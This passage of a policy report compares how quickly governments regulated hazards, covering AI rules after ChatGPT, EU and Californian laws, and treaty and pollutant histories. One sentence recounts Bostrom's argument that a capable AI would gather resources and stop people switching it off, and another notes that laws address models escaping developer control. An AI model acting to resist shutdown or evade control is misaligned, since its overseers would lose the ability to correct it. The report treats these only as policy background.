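For China it gives a median of 10.2 months in the main analysis of the milestones and 31 months in a "collapsed" analysis, which appears to merge related milestones. Merging makes a large difference because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out less than four months apart and the same Chinese regulation covered both. Counted separately, they give two short lags, of 8.5 and 5.0 months, for one regulation. The collapsed median avoids that double counting but rests on even fewer cases.

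In the main analysis, the median for the EU is between 32.1 and 62.2 months. Both figures fit an end date of 2 August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. That date was 32.1 months after ChatGPT's release and 62.2 months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an earlier model, in May 2020. In the more detailed results, 62 months is only a lower bound for the EU.

The study warns that regulators may appear to have responded faster to its later milestones than they did, because one law can cover several earlier products. A model released in July 2025 would have had an EU lag of one month, even though the EU had done nothing in response to it. The medians are rough because they are based on six milestones chosen by one person. They also measure the wait after a new capability, not after a warning, so they are not directly comparable with the 14.5 years from the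 CFC warning to the Montreal Protocol.

### What followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table shows four official responses from the following year that people often compare.

| Response | Date | Days after ChatGPT | Whom it bound | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data-protection order | 30 March 2023 | 120 | OpenAI | ChatGPT returned after four weeks |
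| Chinese measures in force | 15 August 2023 | 258 | Providers serving the Chinese public | Still in use |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Federal agencies and, through them, a few developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU political agreement | Night of 8 December 2023 | 373 | Nobody | Became the AI Act |

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no evident legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The Garante fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

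The order was binding, but it enforced an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since May 2018. That privacy law gave the Garante no general power over what a chatbot can help people do. The 120 days therefore measure how fast one regulator can use a power it already has and should not count as the lag to a first AI rule.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release, and the final text in July. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China but not research or a company's internal use. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, act against illegal content and uphold "core socialist values". A service that can shape public opinion must also pass a security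 assessment and file with the regulator before launch. By April 2026, 868 services had completed the filing, according to IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026).

China's lag may have been even shorter than 258 days. Its rules on "deep synthesis" were written largely with deepfakes in mind, but they also cover text generation and question-and-answer dialogue. Regulators issued them five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect on 10 January 2023, 41 days after the release. But these rules are partly about political control of speech, so they are weak evidence of how quickly China would bind developers to prevent an accident with a very capable model.

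President Joe Biden's executive order was mainly a set of instructions to federal agencies, but it also bound a few companies indirectly. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. Because Biden had issued the order without Congress, President Donald Trump could revoke it without Congress too, and he did so on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

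After 373 days, the EU had reached only a political agreement. Providers there had to comply after 976 days, compared with 258 in China.

### American states and Britain

States passed the first American laws on generative AI. Since 1 May 2024, 518 days after ChatGPT's release, Utah has required some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by high-risk AI that same month, but its legislature postponed the law before it took effect, much as the EU did with its high-risk rules. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, began to apply on 1 January 2026, the day after the online study's count ended.

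These laws make it hard to give one American figure. Counting only federal rules makes the US look unregulated, although a California law covers most of its leading AI developers. Using the first state law would date US regulation to May 2024, but that law, Utah's disclosure rule, did not address most of the hazards people were worried about. Reporting federal and state lags separately seems fairest, as with recombinant DNA, which Cambridge regulated by ordinance while Congress passed nothing. State laws may also be less secure than federal ones. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

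Britain's approach had no legally binding requirements of its own, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles within their own fields. A new government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The British case is therefore censored at 37 months from ChatGPT's release, meaning that the wait for a binding rule was at least that long.

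Britain has binding rules on particular uses of AI. Parliament passed a law on self-driving vehicles in May 2024, though the government does not expect the law's main licensing system to start until late 2027. Since early 2026 it has been a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. A person harmed by a chatbot can still sue under ordinary law, and data-protection law applies to AI developers in Britain as it does in Italy.

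### Dating the recognition of catastrophic risk

A comparison with CFCs or nuclear fallout needs to start from a warning, which the release of ChatGPT was not. The 2016 analysis of software that predicts reoffending is a reasonable starting point for discrimination by courts, but it is unrelated to the fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Many people date public recognition of that fear to 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. The signers wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Five months later, on 1 November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable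 models could cause catastrophic harm.

The statement has an exact date and impressive signatures, but it contains no evidence or argument, so on its own it fails the test for a credible warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in his book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. He reasoned that a machine with almost any goal would have grounds to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, so a machine much more capable than people could be disastrous even if nobody had built it to do harm. Earlier writers had raised similar worries in far less detail. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, for example, warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not really want.

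The main count here starts in July 2014 because the counting convention accepts reasoning that others can check, and many people checked and disputed Bostrom's. A fair objection is that Bostrom was writing about a machine that did not exist, while Molina and Rowland could measure how chlorine reacts and look up how much CFC the factories were making. That puts Bostrom closer to the delegates who debated untried gas shells in 1899, and the count for chemical weapons starts at Ypres, not with that debate. The alternative start date, May 2023, suits readers who think the danger was speculation until capable models existed.

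| Rule | Duties apply from | Years from July 2014 | Years from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 (planned) | 12.5 | 3.6 |

The choice of starting date changes every figure by about nine years, while the three laws are only 1.4 years apart. Counting from the Bletchley summit would shorten the figures in the last column by another five months.

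The AI Act had already been under negotiation for two years when the statement came out, so the EU's 2.2 years overstate how quickly it responded. Work on an ozone treaty was likewise under way before the ozone hole paper. California better shows how long a legislature needs when it starts from nothing. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers.

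### What the three laws require

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers risks such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

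New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the Californian law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As of early December 2026, it is not yet binding.

Both state laws are mostly about transparency, so a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it may be complying. The EU goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks. Under the code of practice, these risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

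The scope of the European duties is not settled, however. Providers must report "serious incidents", but the Act defines that term only for AI systems, such as a medical device, and not for the models behind them. The Commission reads the term as including cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the documents containing this reading bind neither companies nor courts, though they are the most authoritative guide until a court rules. The institute thinks the Commission is probably right, because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of telling regulators about risks that only the developers can see. The duty began in August 2025, but a provider could still dispute the Commission's reading.

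### Treaties without binding force

International rules on AI are further behind. In 2024 the United Nations counted seven leading international initiatives on AI governance, most of them non-binding. Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect* that only the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies had joined all of them, and that more than a hundred countries had joined none.

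The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. States began signing it on 5 September 2024. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it had 21 signatories by October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada but not China, and only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

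The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. After the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. Even if four more countries ratified today, it could not bind anyone until April 2027. The convention was signed 8.3 years after the 2016 analysis of software that predicts reoffending, which concerned the kind of harm the convention addresses. More than 10.5 years after that analysis, the convention is still not in force.

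Ratification may change little for companies. The convention applies to public authorities and firms acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with other private firms. Norway says it will apply the convention's principles directly to those firms. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, which already binds them. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention also excludes national defense.

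Talks on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human input, started earlier and have produced less. Chesterman dates the first efforts at regulation to 2009, when a group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human-rights expert, called for a moratorium, arguing that machines might not be able to tell soldiers from civilians and that nobody might be answerable for their mistakes. His report is the safer starting point for measuring the delay because it sets out the hazard and the reasoning in one public document. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, and the US military has had its own policy on them since 2012, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

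Governments have discussed legal rules on AI weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 a conference of its members failed to open negotiations because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are not settled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. The talks will continue for two more years, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. More than 13 years have already passed since Heyns's report, and the wait for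 rules will probably exceed 15.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take it to another forum, as supporters of the nuclear test ban did in 1996. Campaigners against landmines gave up on the conventional weapons talks in 1996 and got a separate treaty signed by the end of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way might also arrive sooner but leave out the countries most able to build the weapons.

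The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

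## Larger samples of hazards and treaties

CFCs, weapons, recombinant DNA, nuclear tests, social media and AI are only a few cases, most of them famous. Researchers have also compiled larger samples of hazards and of treaties. Histories of pollutants often show waits of several decades, while a typical multilateral treaty takes about three years to negotiate.

### Asbestos, PCBs and leaded petrol

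The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known collection of hazard histories. The agency picked 14 well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. It asked each chapter's writers when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, what that cost and what others could learn. Many of the writers had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote about CFCs, helped discover the ozone hole. A second volume (2013) added leaded petrol and other cases, which the agency chose on the advice of its editors, its scientific committee and an academy of environmental health experts.

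In every case in the first volume, officials had wrongly treated something as harmless, so the collection can't show how long governments usually take to act. Its dates do show how long a delay can last even after a good warning.

The longest wait was for asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British government factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. Her report was the first official acknowledgement of the hazard. Britain issued its first rules on dust in asbestos factories 33 years later, in 1931, but did not decide to ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, until 1998. The EU agreed on a ban in 1999 but gave its members until 2005 to apply it. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain.

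The often-quoted figure of 100 years is therefore the time to a ban, not to the first binding rule. It also combines several diseases. Deane wrote about lung injuries from dust. Scientists identified lung cancer from asbestos in 1955 and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, in 1960, according to the conclusion of the European Environment Agency's second volume. Britain's ban came 38 years after the mesothelioma finding. Further research on a known hazard often finds new kinds of damage, at lower doses than anyone had thought dangerous, a pattern the agency calls "harm expansion".

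There are two plausible dates for when PCBs, a family of oily, fire-resistant chemicals used mainly in electrical equipment, were recognized as a hazard. In 1937 researchers at Harvard published evidence that chemicals of this type damaged the liver. In 1966 the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen reported finding PCBs in fish and eagles. Sweden and Japan restricted them in the early 1970s, about 35 years after the Harvard study and about six years after Jensen's report. In 1976 the US Congress passed a law that banned their manufacture from 1979. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, entered into force in 2004, 67 years after the first warning and 38 years after the second. The 1966 date is better for timing the treaty, which mainly addressed chemicals that spread through the environment, not harm to factory workers.

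Leaded petrol shows that a quick local rule may not last. In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the second volume, report that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. In October 1924 several workers who made the additive went mad and died. After newspapers covered the deaths, New York soon banned sales of leaded petrol, but the ban did not last.

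The workers had absorbed the concentrated additive, which was a different hazard from exhaust fumes in the street. The first prominent public warning about exhaust came from Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, at a federal conference in May 1925. He correctly predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Needleman and Gee put the time from his warning to the phase-out in the United States and Europe at 50 to 70 years. The US Environmental Protection Agency first ordered refiners to reduce the lead in 1973, 48 years after Henderson's warning. European governments, the United States and Canada agreed on a treaty covering leaded petrol in 1998, after 73 years. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, after 96 years.

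An Australian doctor linked lead paint to sick children in 1892. Many governments in Europe and Australia restricted it between 1909 and the 1930s, mainly to protect painters, but the rules also protected children. The United States did not ban it for indoor surfaces until 1971, so Europe's earlier rules did not help American children born in the 1950s.

### Finding the cause and acting on it

The wait for a rule often includes both the time scientists take to find the cause of the harm and the time governments take to act. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, separate these two periods for four pollutants that devastated wildlife. The table gives approximate dates.

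| Pollutant and victims | First sign of harm | Cause identified | Major restriction | Years from first sign | Years from cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides and birds of prey | Late 1940s | By 1962 | 1972, most farm uses of DDT in the United States | About 25 | At least 10 |
| TBT, a ship-paint additive, and sea snails | About 1970 | 1981 | 1982, France | About 12 | About 1 |
| Diclofenac, a cattle drug, and vultures | 1990s | 2004 | 2006, India | About 10 | 2 |
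| 6PPD-quinone, a tire chemical, and coho salmon | Several decades ago | 2020 | None in the United States or EU by May 2026 | Several decades so far | More than 5 |

The last column counts from a warning that identifies a particular hazard, so it is closer to the regulatory lag used for CFCs and the other cases. By that measure, India took only two years to ban the veterinary use of diclofenac, a painkiller that destroys the kidneys of vultures that eat treated cattle. But the short regulatory lag did the vultures little good because the scientific lag had been so long. Their numbers had already fallen by more than 95% by early 2002, before anyone knew why.

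The first restriction on a hazard can also come long before the last. France limited TBT in 1982 to protect its oyster farms, but a worldwide ban did not take full effect until 2008. In the salmon case, there is still no ban, so the full delay is unknown. Rain washes the chemical off roads and into streams, and American officials have mostly looked for ways to clean up the runoff.

These four cases, like the European ones, are famous because they went badly. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci point out that people notice dead vultures and dead salmon, but most species could disappear without anyone knowing. Companies have registered about 350,000 chemicals worldwide, and only about 11% of those registered in the EU have data on their toxicity to aquatic life. Some of the chemicals without data are presumably harmful too, but we can't measure how long it takes to regulate a hazard before anyone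 has recognized it.

The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, puts the time for EU restrictions on chemicals at 2 to 22 years. Even 22 years is far less than the 100 years for asbestos. One reason may be that the EU already has laws for restricting chemicals, so it usually does not have to write a new one for each substance.

### How long treaties take to negotiate

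Until the 2000s, political scientists knew little about how long treaty talks took. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a dataset of 170 agreements, recording how long each took to negotiate, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analyzed 168 agreements, measuring the time from the first written proposal to signature. Those made since 1945 took an average of 2.9 years.

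She found that when an international organization such as the UN made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. This might discourage people who want the UN to start talks on military AI, though the security talks may have taken longer because these organizations took on harder problems.

Negotiating time also varies with how long an agreement is meant to last. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term. They attribute the difference to the "shadow of the future", meaning that a government that expects to live with a bad bargain for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one. Governments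 may also choose short agreements for easier subjects, in which case adding an end date to an agreement on a hard subject would save less time. The chemical, biological and test-ban treaties all have unlimited duration.

Rose and Moser, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009 and found that talks with more countries took longer. If security negotiations follow the same pattern, an AI agreement between two governments might be quicker than one among 190.

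A treaty reached quickly can still be weak. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked. In the strictest group, an independent body can verify what states are doing; in the second, states report on themselves; and in the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

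Wan and colleagues are more hopeful about the procedure behind the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Countries tired of the consensus rule in the UN talks on conventional weapons started their own process in 2007. They agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. They met the deadline, and 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in the war in Ukraine.

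Even this short negotiation came long after Sweden and several other countries proposed banning some cluster weapons in the mid-1970s. The treaty took more than 30 years measured from that proposal, but less than two measured from the start of the successful talks.

### A forecast for an agreement on AI training

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used treaty data of this kind to forecast how long the United States and China would need to reach an agreement regulating large training runs for advanced AI. The agreement would aim to prevent a catastrophe from AI that does not do what its makers intend. Guest took the average negotiating time for each of five reference classes and weighted the averages.

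| Reference class | What the time covers | Mean in years | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
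| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Those multilateral agreements that dealt with security and came from a great power's proposal | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 100% | 4.54 |

The result is about 4.5 years, and it depends heavily on the inspection agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not making any, and each negotiates its own agreement with the agency. These agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute two-fifths of the total. The other four classes average 3.3 years. Some of the agreements' extra length comes from the way he counted, because he measured them, unlike the other classes, to their entry into force.

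The five classes also overlap. The fifth is a subset of the fourth, and both come from Simonelli's data, which therefore supply half the weight. Guest recognized that the overlap made the spread in his figures look too narrow, and he used his judgment to try to allow for this.

He then adjusted the average for how he expected AI to differ. Mainly, he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than usual, though they might also delay to learn which safety measures worked best. His final estimate was around four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

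Those four years start at what Guest called a "risk awareness moment", after which leaders and the public are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become politically possible. In 2023 he thought this had not yet happened. The vague talk of "joint guardrails" between Trump and Xi in November 2026 probably doesn't meet his condition, since it produced no written commitment to restrict anything.

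The estimate also assumes that the two countries respond to the alarm by negotiating seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even if advocates pushed hard for an agreement. He multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. If four years is the midpoint of his estimate, the chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm is about 20%. He did not estimate when the alarm would come, so his forecast does not include a calendar date.

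He was optimistic about what would happen after signature, giving a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. The Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force in two months, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years. Informal compliance is also only soft law, and it can end suddenly, as the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium did.

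### Why the treaty figures are so short

Treaty data begin when someone proposes a text or opens talks. By then, scientists have usually recognized the hazard, and at least one government has decided it wants an agreement. The data leave out the time these earlier steps took. The next table shows how much this matters for six treaties covered in earlier cases.

| Treaty | Start of the talks that produced it | Years from that start to signature | Years from the warning to signature |
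|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Formal talks, October 1958 | 4.8 | 9.4 |
| Geneva Protocol (gas) | Conference, May 1925 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| Montreal Protocol | Protocol talks, December 1986 | 0.8 | 13.2 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Formal talks, January 1994 | 2.7 | 42.6 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal, 1968 | 3.7 | About 48 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | About 13 | 77.7 |

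The negotiations took about four years on average, close to Guest's figure, so these treaties did not take unusually long to negotiate. The full waits, counted from the warning, averaged more than 33 years because most of the delay came before the final talks began.

Even the shorter count depends partly on the choice of starting date. If Nehru's call for a standstill in April 1954 is treated as the first proposal for the partial test ban, the count is 9.3 years instead of 4.8. The Montreal Protocol talks were short partly because diplomats had spent the early 1980s arguing over the same subject.

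Treaty samples also leave out failed talks. For example, an average of completed agreements would not include the six years of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The hazard histories have the opposite bias, because their editors looked for warnings that governments had neglected.

Most of the treaty figures end at signature, but states that sign a treaty do not always ratify it. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases using the same database of 128 arms control agreements. It reports that, by the UN's current count, 25 of the 143 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty have not ratified it. The same is true of 21 of the 95 signatories of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would withdraw its signature.

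Andersson Sundén and colleagues expected badly designed treaties to have larger gaps, but they found no significant link between the size of the gap and the number of verification measures, whether a treaty had procedures for disputes, or whether it had two parties or many. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters most. The US Senate, for instance, must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the longer approval takes, the more likely a new government is to oppose the treaty. This explanation fits the failure of the nuclear test ban in the Senate, but it comes from individual cases and earlier research, not from the database.

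### How often an early warning is wrong

Some warnings are false, so a government that acts quickly on all of them will sometimes restrict harmless things. Asbestos and leaded petrol make earlier regulation look obviously right because the warnings about both were correct. The first *Late lessons* volume included no false alarms. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered solid enough.

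For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched publications and websites, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

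Only four of the 88 passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return, which did not happen.
- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because regulators believed it caused cancer in people.
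- For about 20 years from the late 1960s, American regulators were reluctant to approve the use of radiation to kill germs in food, although it was safe for consumers.

The swine flu program shows that a false alarm can lead to harm. After a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them, experts feared a repeat of the 1918 epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. Officials stopped the program because the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Two studies had already suggested that the virus was mild. One committee member had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have been the better plan in hindsight.

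Hansen and Tickner rejected the other 84 cases, about a third of them because the risks were real. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government program found in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive mountain forests. In another third, the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included scares that led to no regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and cases in which critics had considered only one of several risks. Others involved trade-offs. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so American regulators reduced them instead of banning them.

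The European Environment Agency cites the four confirmed cases as evidence that the danger of false alarms is smaller than people claim. It adds that a mistaken restriction can usually be lifted, while some damage is permanent. A harmful chemical that stays in the environment for a century, for example, can keep doing harm long after it is banned. The argument works well for hazards such as CFCs but is weaker for swine flu, where the vaccine itself probably killed people.

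Critics of precaution object both to excessive rules on small risks and to rules on risks that do not exist. Cambridge Network, a British business group, reports their view that the precautionary principle is a "blunt instrument" for beating new technologies to death. The review counts only rules on nonexistent risks as false alarms, so a rule that costs billions to prevent one death a year would not qualify. Gary Marchant, the law professor who writes about the pacing problem, used the vaccine scare as an example of excessive precaution. The review excluded it because health agencies never restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents refused it.

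Nuclear power shows how much the definition matters. John Graham, an American specialist in risk regulation, argued that a halt to new reactors after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had left the United States dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner replied that no rule had imposed the halt, and that utilities had been canceling and delaying reactors since the mid-1970s because of cost. They seem right that fear was not the main cause. But their method cannot count the benefits people lose when a technology spreads too slowly.

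The standard of proof also tends to keep the count of confirmed false alarms low. Regulators can act on a suspicion, but a critic must show with high confidence that the suspicion was wrong, which can take decades. The 2013 review listed mobile phones and brain cancer as an uncertain case. In 2024, a large review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Phones would count as a confirmed false alarm only if regulators had restricted them because of that fear, but the finding shows that an uncertain case can later be resolved in the critics' favor.

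The 88 cases came from lists that critics had compiled to make a point, and they include alarms that never led to a rule, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which early regulation turns out to be mistaken. Estimating that rate would require taking a fair sample of precautionary rules and checking how many dealt with real risks. The count shows that critics called many things false alarms that were not, or that nobody could yet judge. It is much weaker evidence about the next warning. The strict 1976 rules on ordinary recombinant DNA experiments might well qualify as a false alarm under the review's definition, although the scientists who asked for caution had good reasons at the time.

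## Why some rules came quickly and others slowly

Each figure in the table is the number of years from the starting event in the first column. Where no treaty deals with the hazard, the third column lists an EU law instead. A dash means the count includes no earlier national rule.

| Hazard and starting event | First national rule in force | Treaty or EU law | Signed or adopted | In force | Applied | What it left out |
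|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1974 paper | 4.3 (US, sprays) | Montreal Protocol | 13.2 | 14.5 | 15.0 | About half of CFC use, at first |
| Gas, 1915 attack at Ypres | – | Geneva Protocol | 10.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 | Production and stockpiles |
| Gas, 1915 attack at Ypres | – | Chemical Weapons Convention | 77.7 | 82.0 | 82.0 | Four states still outside it |
| Germ weapons, 1924 report | – | Geneva Protocol | About 1 | About 4 | About 4 | Production and stockpiles |
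| Germ weapons, 1924 report | – | Biological Weapons Convention | About 48 | About 51 | About 51 | Inspection |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973 letter | 4.9 (Britain) | Cartagena Protocol | 26.4 | 30.0 | 30.0 | Most laboratory work |
| Nuclear tests, 1954 Bravo test | – | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 | Underground tests |
| Nuclear tests, 1954 Bravo test | – | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 42.6 | Not yet (more than 72) | Not yet | Nothing, but it is not in force |
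| Illegal posts, 2009 report | 8.4 (Germany) | Digital Services Act | 13.4 | 13.5 | 14.8 | Users outside the EU |
| Election manipulation, 2010 paper | 8.7 (France) | Digital Services Act | 12.4 | 12.6 | 13.8 | Users outside the EU |
| Children's mental health, 2011 report | 10.2 (China) | Digital Services Act | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.9 | A minimum age |
| Software that predicts reoffending, 2016 analysis | – | AI Act | 8.0 | 8.2 | 11.5 (planned) | Public bodies' existing systems, until 2030 |
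| Catastrophic AI, 2014 book | – | AI Act | 9.9 | 10.1 | 11.1 | Models not offered in the EU |
| Autonomous weapons, 2013 report | – | None | Not yet (more than 13) | Not yet | Not yet | No specific rule exists |

Three rules were in force within five years: the American ban on CFC sprays, Britain's duty to report genetic experiments, and the ban on using germ weapons. Six factors may explain why some rules came quickly and others slowly: a visible disaster, a cheap substitute, a small number of actors, existing legal powers, the ability to check compliance, and military or commercial rivalry.

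### Visible disasters

None of the three fastest rules followed a disaster. When governments adopted them, nobody had measured any ozone loss or traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA or an army. The rules that followed obvious disasters took longer, 9.6 years after Bravo and 12.8 after Ypres. The Montreal Protocol entered into force only 3.6 years after the ozone hole paper, but diplomats had already been working on the problem for years, so a disaster probably helps most when an agreement is already partly negotiated.

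Disasters have so far mattered less for AI rules than for rules in some other industries. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* gives the example of liquid sulfanilamide, a drug that poisoned more than 100 Americans in 1937 and led to a new drug law the next year. For AI, the same paper counts 0.15 regulatory events a month before ChatGPT and one a month afterward, when news coverage of AI was unusually favorable. Its statistical tests could not establish whether public attention caused the increase.

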